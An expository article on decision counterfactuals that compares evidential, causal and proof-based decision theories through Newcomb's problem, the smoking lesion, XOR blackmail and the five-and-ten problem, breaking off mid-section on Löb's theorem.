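# Causal grounding of counterfactual reasoning in decision theories

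## Predicted choices and the question "what if I acted otherwise?"

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. To compare its options, an agent has to ask what would happen if it chose each one. Each answer is called a *decision counterfactual* because the agent will take only one option, so most of the answers describe events that never occur.

The question "what if I acted otherwise?" is usually easy to answer. A driver deciding whether to take the motorway estimates how long each route will take, and the traffic does not depend on her thoughts about it. The question is harder when something else in the world already reflects the choice she is about to make. For example, someone may have studied her and forecast what she will do, or a person who thinks exactly as she does may face the same choice in another room. Philosophers, and more recently statisticians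 and computer scientists, have given incompatible answers about whether supposing a different choice then means supposing a different forecast too, and much of their argument depends on a few invented cases.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. As far as the agent knows, Nozick's predictor has never been wrong about her. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky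 and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) lists conditions that close loopholes in the basic story. The agent has ample time to think, but only after the predictor has filled the boxes, so her thinking cannot change what they contain. The predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent plays once and cares only about her own winnings, so she has no reason to build a reputation. Nothing she knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, gives her reason to think the predictor is more or less reliable for her than for others, so she cannot assume that she is harder to predict than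 the people in its track record.

That record is the basis of the argument for one-boxing. Among people who took one box, 99% found a million dollars in it, while 99% of those who took both found the opaque box empty. The expected yield is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. The argument also works with a predictor only slightly better than chance. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) showed that the calculation favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. This threshold is 0.5005 for these prizes.

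The argument for two-boxing is that the million is either in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Two-boxing brings $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it isn't. An option that does better than another in every state of the world *dominates* it, so an agent who one-boxes seems to be throwing away $1,000. Because the difference is the same either way, the argument doesn't use the record, and the agent doesn't need to estimate how likely the million is.

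However, dominance reasoning can go wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that he should not study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. He wrongly treats passing and failing as fixed, when studying raises his chance of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts.

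One-boxers and two-boxers can both accept this requirement and still disagree about what "independent" means in it. The forecast is causally independent of the agent's choice, since she cannot influence it, but it is not probabilistically independent, since her choice is excellent evidence of what the forecast was. Whether one option dominates also depends on how the table is laid out. If its columns are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither option dominates. To defend the original table, a two-boxer has to say that the states should be things the agent cannot influence, which includes the contents of the box but not the correctness of the forecast. That may well be right, but it is a view about what the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that she acts otherwise. The dominance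 argument depends on that view and so cannot establish it. By Neal's count, fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

### A twin and a lesion

The question can also arise without a predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each can cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Both players know all this, including that they reason alike.

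These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast, and Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same. He pointed out that the forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the agent cannot affect it. No one even has to make a forecast. The million only has to depend on some process that *could* be used to predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner is such a replica, usually a poor one, but the prediction needs a reliability of only 0.5005. Lewis took the thousand in both puzzles, however alike the prisoners might be.

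People rarely meet exact copies of themselves. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) expect AI systems to do so more often, because other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code and model weights. Their version of the dilemma involves two programs with identical code.

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, prompts the opposite intuition. In this problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two are correlated only because a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

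Most people who consider the case say she should smoke. Abstaining would be evidence of good health, but it would not improve her health. Yet the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, where a background state that the agent cannot influence determines whether she gets the million, her act is evidence about that state, and she can take a sure $1,000. So anyone who takes one box and also smokes has to identify a relevant difference between a predictor and a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

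### The agent inside its own model

To see why that might matter, suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem lists everything that bears on her choice. The list includes the contents of the opaque box and the forecast they depend on. The forecast depends in turn on what the predictor learned about how she reasons, and she is reasoning now. Her model of the world therefore includes a model of the deliberation in which she is using it, with the result left unspecified.

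This circularity is harmless in itself, though it sounds paradoxical. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent can include a variable for the output of its own calculation without knowing the variable's value. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct programs that contain and manipulate accurate descriptions of themselves.

Supposing a different output is hard. If a predictor never errs and an agent is about to take both boxes, the opaque box is empty. When she asks what would happen if she took only that box, she cannot keep both the empty box and the infallible predictor, because together they contradict her one-boxing. If she keeps the box empty, she imagines an infallible predictor making a mistake and concludes that one-boxing would have left her with nothing. If she keeps the predictor infallible, she imagines that the million was there all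 along. With a 99% accurate predictor, the combination is improbable rather than contradictory, but she still has to decide what stays the same. More information about the boxes or the predictor would not settle this, since she already knows all the relevant facts.

The predictor's method determines how literally the world contains a model of the agent's reasoning. Neal argues that a forecaster using ordinary statistical patterns and today's technology could predict well enough to create the conflict. Such a forecaster might know a good deal about her without tracing any of her thoughts. Neal holds that near-perfect accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates those thoughts. A statistical predictor is much more like the lesion than the phrase "reliable predictor" suggests, and arguments that rest on the predictor's grasp of the agent's reasoning have less force when applied to it.

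### One formula, several readings of "supposing"

The rival theories share more than their quarrel over the boxes suggests. Each tells the agent to choose the act *a* with the highest expected utility, which one can write as

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, supposing *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. U(*o*) is the value of an outcome to the agent, and P(*o*, supposing *a*) is its probability in the scenario where she does *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares, who adapt this formula from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, describe the scenario as something the agent constructs, like notes on scratch paper. She copies her model of the world, alters the copy so that it shows her doing *a*, and works out how well she fares in it. She does the same for her other options. The theories differ over "supposing", that is, over what the model must contain and how she should alter it.

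On one reading, supposing an act means conditioning on it, as one would on a piece of news. The agent sets aside every possibility in which she does not do *a* and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The probability of an outcome given the act is then P(*o* | *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*). Conditional probabilities reflect evidence, even when one event has no influence on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, this is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does not influence the second.

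The causal reading needs a *causal graph* as well as probabilities. This is a diagram in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. In the graph for the smoking lesion, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and from both smoking and cancer to the agent's utility. No arrow runs between smoking and cancer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, attaches an equation to every node that determines the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from background factors outside the model. The equations work in one direction only, so changing the lesion would change who smokes, but changing who smokes would not change the lesion.

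With such a model, the agent can suppose an act by *intervening*. She deletes the equation that normally determines the act, sets the act to the value she is considering, and recalculates everything downstream. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) states as a theorem that, in models without causal loops, this corresponds to deleting exactly the arrows that enter the act's node in the diagram. The notation, do(*X* = *x*), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out that a randomised experiment does something similar in practice. When a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, the factors that usually decide it have no influence.

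### The smoking lesion in numbers

The smoking lesion shows how much the two readings can differ. The cancer rates and payoffs below come from the story. The other figures are illustrative, and the argument does not depend on their exact values. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. The agent considers herself a typical member of this population.

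If she conditions on smoking, her probability of having the lesion rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because half of all people smoke (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) and four fifths of those smokers have the lesion. Her probability of cancer is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, and her chance of avoiding it is 0.206. Smoking is therefore worth 0.206 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $207,000. If she conditions on abstaining, the probability of the lesion falls to 0.2 and the chance of avoiding cancer rises to 0.794, so abstaining is worth $794,000.

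Now let her intervene. In the unaltered model, the probability of any combination of lesion, smoking and cancer is a product of three factors:

P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

The intervention do(smoking = yes) removes the middle factor and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of the lesion stays at 0.5, and the probability of avoiding cancer is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5. Since do(smoking = no) gives the same probability, the options differ only in the pleasure of smoking.

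| Supposition | Probability of lesion | Chance of escaping cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on smoking | 0.8 | 0.206 | $207,000 |
| Condition on abstaining | 0.2 | 0.794 | $794,000 |
| do(smoking = yes) | 0.5 | 0.5 | $501,000 |
| do(smoking = no) | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 |

Conditioning thus favours abstaining by $587,000, while intervening favours smoking by $1,000. The difference comes entirely from the column for the lesion. When two things share a cause and neither affects the other, conditioning on one changes the probability of the cause, and therefore of the other effect, whereas intervening on one cuts its link to the cause. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that the two operations differ in such a case. Statisticians call the influence of a shared cause confounding, and a doctor who ignored it would misjudge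 her treatments.

Conditioning on an act and intervening on it give the same answer when the act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. For example, a student deciding whether to study should study under either method if passing is worth the effort. Most everyday decisions are like this, so they cannot be used to test the theories against each other.

The methods also differ in what the agent has to know. MacDermott and colleagues explain that for conditioning, she could in principle watch similar agents in the same situation and record what they did and how they fared. For intervening, she would need something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would also have to be unable to foresee the assignments. Otherwise it could fill the boxes to match, and the trial would reproduce the correlation it was meant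 to break.

### Causal grounding and direct evaluation

Changing a few labels turns the lesion graph into a graph of Newcomb's problem. The agent's predisposition replaces the lesion, with one arrow to her act and another to the forecast, which determines the contents of the box. Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act and so favours one-boxing, while causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the act and so favours two-boxing.

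The graph leaves open whether the physical act is the right thing to intervene on. Someone might add a node for the agent's predisposition, or for the result of the computation that she and the predictor's model of her both carry out, and intervene there. The arrows out of such a node lead to both the forecast and the act, so the intervention changes both. All these proposals use *causal grounding*, in which the agent derives her decision counterfactuals from a model of what depends on what, by setting a variable and following the arrows out of it. Those who use this method can disagree sharply about which variables belong in the graph, and in particular about whether a forecast can depend on the output of a computation.

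In *direct evaluation*, the agent supposes "I do this" and works out what follows without using the graph. She can do this by conditional probability, as in the first half of the smoking calculation, or by logical proof from a description of herself and her surroundings. She doesn't need a theory of causation or have to decide where to cut the graph, but she also can't use the cut to distinguish the lesion from a real effect of smoking. If she wants to smoke and still take one box, she has to find the difference between the two cases in her evidence or in what she can prove.

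## Evidential decision theory: conditioning on one's own act

Evidential decision theory is the simplest form of direct evaluation. The agent treats the supposition that she performs an act as news and works out how good the world would probably be if the news were true. She then performs the act that would be the best news. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Arif Ahmed defended Jeffrey's version in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In his review of Ahmed's book, Weirich (2015) describes the dispute with causal decision theory as a choice between auspicious acts and efficacious acts.

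### Jeffrey's formula

Let *a* be an act and *x* everything the agent has observed so far. EDT reads "supposing *a*" as an ordinary conditional probability:

E(U | *a*, *x*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *x*) × U(*o*)

The agent has to condition on all her evidence, including anything she has noticed about herself.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs the probability of the million given each choice. Let *q* be her initial probability that she will take one box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the probability that she takes one box *and* the million is there is 0.99*q*. Dividing by *q* gives 0.99. The same calculation for two-boxing gives 0.01(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*) = 0.01. These probabilities match the frequencies in the predictor's record, so EDT gives the values already calculated from that record, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Because *q* cancels out, an agent who thinks she will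 probably take both boxes still gets these figures and takes one.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, show that this calculation differs from its causal counterpart in only one term. They divide the state of the world into the factors that the act influences and those it does not, and call the second group *K*. EDT weights each possible *K* by P(*K* | *a*), while CDT weights it by P(*K*). EDT therefore treats an act as evidence about things it cannot affect. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which may be a way of putting off work and also evidence that the air in the room is bad.

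Jeffrey's formula also gives the same answer however the agent lays out her decision table. If the columns are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", one-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 and two-boxing to 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, which are the same totals as before. The student who thought studying was wasted effort now gets the right answer, because passing is more probable given that he studies. An evidentialist therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which states are independent of the acts. Ahmed accepts dominance reasoning only where the acts are no evidence about the states, so he doesn't accept it in Newcomb's problem.

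### Choosing without a causal model

Much of EDT's appeal comes from how little the agent needs to know to apply it. Ahmed argues that it is simpler than CDT because it doesn't use information about causal relations, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his comments on Ahmed's book, agrees that EDT is conceptually simpler and counts this in its favour. The agent can get the probabilities from a record of how similar people fared, and she doesn't have to say what the predictor would have forecast if she had chosen differently.

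The formula is also intuitive. If the agent wants to know how well she will do by taking one box, the relevant possibilities are those in which she takes one box, and the probability of the million within them is P(million | one box). Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they concede that, put this way, it is far from clear that the theory is irrational.

Ahmed adds a case with no predictor. Alice is confident that her choice is both free and determined by the past. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. If Alice takes the second bet, P is true and she gains $1. If she takes the first, P is false and she loses $1. EDT therefore recommends the second bet. CDT recommends the first, because the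 past is settled and the first bet pays $9 more whether P is true or false.

Ahmed thinks intuition favours the second bet. Weirich replies on behalf of causalists that if Alice takes the first bet and loses her dollar, she would have lost ten by taking the second. But this reply requires supposing that she takes the second bet even though the past caused her not to, which Alice is confident cannot happen. The case shows why evidentialists distrust such suppositions, but it won't persuade a causalist who already accepts them in Newcomb's problem.

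The claim that EDT needs only observed frequencies must be qualified. Sjölander distinguishes the average utility of people who perform an act, which is a fact about a population, from an agent's own model of that average. In his definition of EDT, the agent maximises the average given by her model. The two averages can differ when she knows something that sets her apart from the people in the record. She usually does, since she knows what she wants and how her deliberation is going, and is sometimes nearly sure what she will do.

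### When the agent expects her own choice

The calculation for Newcomb's problem divided by *q* and by 1 − *q*. If the agent is certain that she will take both boxes, *q* is zero and the value of one-boxing is 0/0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that EDT ignores any act with probability zero, so this agent takes both boxes, the only option left. Likewise, an agent who is certain of one-boxing takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977) with the general point that extreme enough expectations can make an EDT agent do anything. For example, an agent who is certain that she will choose $1 over $100 takes the $1.

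People are rarely so certain about themselves, but a computer program with an accurate description of its own workings might be. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. A sufficiently accurate description of that world gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will perform, so EDT has no alternatives to compare it with. The usual remedy is to require some uncertainty about the act. Everitt and colleagues, for example, require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability, whatever the hidden state of the world.

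A positive probability makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Suppose we learn that someone picked up a $1 bill when she could have had a $100 bill. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. Her choice is evidence about why she took the smaller bill, but that evidence is irrelevant to what she would get by taking it, which is what she needs to know when deciding.

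In their cosmic ray problem, an agent must take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny probability of striking her brain and reversing her choice, in which case she will need a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes. Conditional on taking the $100, she then expects to end up $900 poorer, so she keeps taking the $1.

How confident she must be in her own bad choice depends on how likely a ray is. Let ε be the probability of a ray, and let *q* now be the probability that she would take the $100 if no ray struck. When both are small, the probability of a ray given that she takes the $100 is about ε/(*q* + ε). The $100 looks worse than the $1 only if this exceeds 0.099, which requires *q* to be less than about nine times ε. If rays strike one agent in a million, she must think her chance of taking the $100 without a ray is below about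 nine in a million.

The agent's opinion of herself is accurate, though an evidentialist can fairly say that no sensible person has it and that the fault lies in the opinion. She takes the $1, as she expected, and whenever she finds herself with the $100 she really has been unlucky, so she never sees evidence against her opinion. An agent who expects to take the $100 is equally right about herself and is $99 better off, but under EDT neither has a reason to change. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a CDT agent, who ignores the correlation, takes the $100 and thereby proves the warning false.

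### The tickle defence

Self-knowledge can also work in EDT's favour. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who conditions on the act seemed to have reason to give up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be a bad sign. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that this conclusion leaves out evidence the agent already has.

His argument starts from the premise that the lesion leads people to smoke only by making them want to. Someone who wants to smoke can notice this craving, the "tickle", before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, her decision gives her no further evidence about the lesion, because among people with the same craving, those with the lesion smoke no more often than those without it. The craving *screens off* the lesion from the act, meaning that the two are independent given the craving.

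Adding cravings to the population from the earlier calculation shows the effect. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel a craving and 10% of people without it do. Suppose also that 87.5% of those who feel the craving smoke, and 12.5% of those who don't, whether or not they have the lesion. These figures give the same smoking rates as before. Since half the population has the lesion, an agent who notices a craving should think that she has it with probability 0.9, so her chance of escaping cancer is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108. Once she has noticed the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so that chance is the same if she smokes and if she abstains. Smoking is worth $109,000 and abstaining $108,000, so under EDT she should smoke.

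Critics of EDT have largely accepted this. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that the original problem is contrived, since it requires the agent not to know her own desires. They add that no one would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so the correlation that worries her could not exist there. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

The basic complaint has survived, however. In *An odd decision theory*, Pruss (2025) imagines a gene that causes a horrible death and makes its carriers very likely to choose one flavour of ice cream. EDT appears to recommend the other flavour, however it tastes. If the gene works by making people like the flavour, Eells's argument applies and the agent can eat what she likes. If the gene influences her choice in a way she cannot detect, the argument doesn't apply, and EDT has her give up the better ice cream only because choosing it would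 be evidence that she has the gene.

Eells applied the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem and concluded that EDT recommends taking both boxes. He held that the forecast and the choice both result from the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she can feel their influence before she acts. Suppose that, given what she feels, the million is in the box with probability *f*, and that her choice gives no further information about its contents. One-boxing is then worth *f* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. An evidentialist who follows Eells agrees with CDT about both cases, but gives up the winnings that attract many people to EDT.

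Whether she has to follow him depends on the predictor. If her choice adds no information, the predictor is right with probability *f* when she takes one box and 1 − *f* when she takes both, and these can't both be 0.99. Neal's conditions keep the accuracy equal for both choices whatever the agent notices about herself, so no tickle can screen off the forecast. The predictor must then have picked up something about her that she cannot find by introspection, so she still takes one box under EDT.

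This lets the evidentialist smoke and also take one box. She smokes because she can feel what the lesion does to her, and she takes one box because she can't feel what the predictor has seen. But this distinction depends on whether she can detect an influence, not on whether anyone has modelled her reasoning. If an undetectable lesion were as well correlated with her choices as the forecast is, EDT would treat it just like the predictor. Neal regards one-boxing against a forecaster who relies on statistical patterns as a plain mistake.

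### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case to get round Eells's defence, now known as XOR blackmail after the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs and never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The letter explains the whole arrangement, and the predictor sends it only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not.

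| | She would pay on receiving the letter | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

Once the letter arrives, the agent knows that she is in the top left or the bottom right of the table. Conditional on paying, the probability of termites is 0 and she loses $1,000. Conditional on refusing, the probability is 1 and she loses $1,000,000. Under EDT, she should therefore pay, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

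Introspection doesn't help her. Even if she knows exactly how she feels about paying, the letter guarantees that refusal goes with termites, as long as she gives refusal some positive probability. Her inclinations can't screen off a connection that has no exceptions. Requiring a *ratifiable* act, one that still looks best once she is certain of performing it, doesn't help either, because an agent who is sure that she will pay still prefers paying. Yudkowsky and Soares think she can escape only by giving paying a probability of zero, so that EDT cannot consider it. They cite the philosopher James Joyce's objection that a theory isn't the correct account of rational choice if it works only after someone else has found the right act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

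The predictor's infallibility is important to this argument. If the predictor could err and relied only on inclinations that the agent can feel herself, then, given those inclinations and the letter, her decision would tell her nothing more about termites, and Eells's reasoning would let her refuse. XOR blackmail defeats the tickle defence only if the predictor knows more about her than introspection reveals. EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem under the same condition, so an evidentialist who favours taking one box can't easily dismiss the blackmailer as unrealistic.

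Soares and Fallenstein's original story shows how expensive the disposition to pay can be. A program that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code sends it a message asking for $100 million on the same terms as the letter. A program that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A program that would refuse has an expected loss of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

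### Managing the news

Evidentialists can answer that these averages include cases in which no letter arrives, and an agent who has the letter knows that hers is not one of them. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Causal decision theorists reason similarly about Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein report their reply to the one-boxers' greater winnings, which is that two-boxers do better both among people whose opaque box is empty and among people whose box is full. A causalist who compares only people in the same situation there needs a reason not to do so here. She could say that the contents of the box don't depend on the act, while membership in the group of letter-receiving payers does, but that brings back the causal notion that EDT was meant to avoid.

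Another answer is that the agent conditions too late. Before any letter arrives, she can condition on a *policy*, a rule that fixes what she will do after each possible observation. Her policy is no evidence about termites, and refusing saves her $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Conditioning before she learns about the letter therefore gives the causalist's answer. Treating her future policy as evidence is not enough, though. Everitt and colleagues define a version of EDT that does this but takes past observations as given, so an agent following it would still pay once the letter had come.

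In 1981, David Lewis made the charge that underlies these cases, that EDT is "an irrational policy of managing the news" and suits an ostrich. Ahmed returned to the charge in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), where he prefers to call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommends tampering with one's own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend the pill, because an agent's taking it would not be evidence of a better world.

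An agent who follows EDT will, however, pay to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes regardless of what she sees, and that the predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take only the opaque box and probably find the million, so she pays the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein find this only mildly embarrassing for EDT, because the payment keeps her from making a later choice that she now expects to regret.

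They consider another of their cases much more serious, and it doesn't need a predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to release their prisoner, John (heads), or torture him (tails). John then goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light shows the colour that matches the coin (green for heads, red for tails) with probability 0.9. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red however the coin landed. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

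If John doesn't pay, he should assign probability 0.9 to being tortured. If he does pay, he may have rigged the light in front of him earlier, and a rigged light is no evidence about the coin. With one technical adjustment (a second coin makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim), Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that paying lowers his probability of torture to about 0.867. Because he cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, he should pay according to EDT.

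People who pay in this case suffer torture exactly as often as people who don't. They only see more red lights, so each light is a weaker sign of torture. The evidentialist therefore can't say, as she could about the letter, that payers fare better than others in the same position, and the appeal to greater winnings counts against her. The tickle defence doesn't help her either, because the relevant evidence is John's choice, not a feeling that precedes it. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) gives another case, with a series of choices, in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

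Some amendments would change the verdict. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that requiring John's act to be ratifiable would plausibly stop him from paying, but they doubt the requirement because it sometimes rules out every available act. *Egan and Agents* proposes that, in Newcomb cases, the agent replace her real conditional probabilities with fictitious ones that are equal for every act. To know when to do this, she has to recognise that a feature of her situation is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them. She would therefore need causal information, which Jeffrey's formula does not require.

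## Agents that prove what follows from their own output

An agent can also evaluate an act by proving what follows from it, without needing a record of how similar agents fared. This suits a computer program that has access to its own source code and to a description of the world it runs in. The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if my program outputs *a*, then my utility is *u*", and outputs the *a* with the highest proven *u*. Much of the theory appeared in online forum posts rather than in journals, but the central proofs are short enough for a reader to check.

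### From Dai's theory to a search for proofs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) described an AI's decision algorithm that has its own source code and an input containing all its memories and sensory data. To compare two outputs, the algorithm works out how each would affect every program that calls it with that input, or that calls a different subroutine that logically must return the same result. Dai treats the physical universe as one large program, so a predictor who simulates the agent is another part of that program where the agent's output appears. His theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because the algorithm picks the best response to each input without first updating its beliefs on that input.

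Dai left open how the algorithm would trace these consequences. He assumed that it had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for judging how likely they were. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced this subroutine with a search for proofs. Everything in his setting is deterministic. A function called world() calls a function called agent() and returns the agent's utility, and the agent can read the source code of both. Newcomb's problem then takes two lines, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

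```
opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
return opaque if agent() == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The first line is the predictor, which never errs because it runs the agent's own code. The second line pays the agent. The agent goes through all proofs up to some maximum length, looking for theorems that connect its output, A, with its utility, U. Two of them follow from these lines alone:

A = 1 → U = 1,000,000

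A = 2 → U = 1,000

The agent returns the act with the highest proven utility, so it takes one box. It doesn't need a causal graph, and it doesn't have to decide whether the forecast depends on its choice.

The same method works in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the twin is an exact copy of the agent and world() calls agent() once for each prisoner. Both calls return the same value, so the agent can prove that cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000, and it cooperates. If the twin's program has different source code, the agent must first prove that the two programs always return the same output, and can then use the same argument.

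Soares and Fallenstein's agent searches in a different order. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first act (strictly, policy) that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. In one of their examples, a researcher who has the agent's original source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing. It can't prove that paying leads to this outcome, because the researcher would release the virus against a program that pays. It can prove that refusing does, because the program the researcher studied would refuse too, so it refuses.

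### Conditionals with false "if" clauses

The arrow in these theorems is the *material conditional* of elementary logic, which is true whenever its "if" clause is false. Since the agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box, the sentence "if the agent takes both boxes, it receives a billion dollars" is true, and so is every other conditional with the same "if" clause. An agent that proved this sentence would take both boxes to get the billion.

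Slepnev shows that this cannot happen by supposing that the agent does find such a proof. No other act has a higher proven utility, so the agent takes both boxes. The theorem's "if" clause is then true, but the agent receives only $1,000, so the theorem is false. A *sound* formal system, one that proves only truths, therefore contains no such proof. A deterministic agent with complete access to its own code can thus still compare acts it will not perform.

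However, this argument only rules out proofs that make an act look too good. If a proof makes an act look too bad, the agent avoids the act, and the "if" clause stays false. A reader of Slepnev's post explained why a thorough search is safe here too. Suppose the agent proves two different utilities for one act. It can then prove that it will not perform the act, and therefore that the act yields any utility, including the highest. It would then perform the act, but a sound system cannot prove that the agent will not perform an act it does perform. An agent that stops searching early, however, may find the misleading proof and miss the genuine one.

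### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, constructed an agent that takes the $5 because of a valid proof. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that this could happen. A separate program, the searcher, supplies the agent with proofs. If the agent receives a valid proof that one act is best, it performs that act. Otherwise it decides by other means.

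The construction uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" for a sentence P in its language, it can prove P. If the system is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, this conditional is true for every P, but the system can prove it only for sentences that it can prove anyway. When P is "0 = 1", for example, the conditional amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, and a system that proved this claim would also prove 0 = 1.

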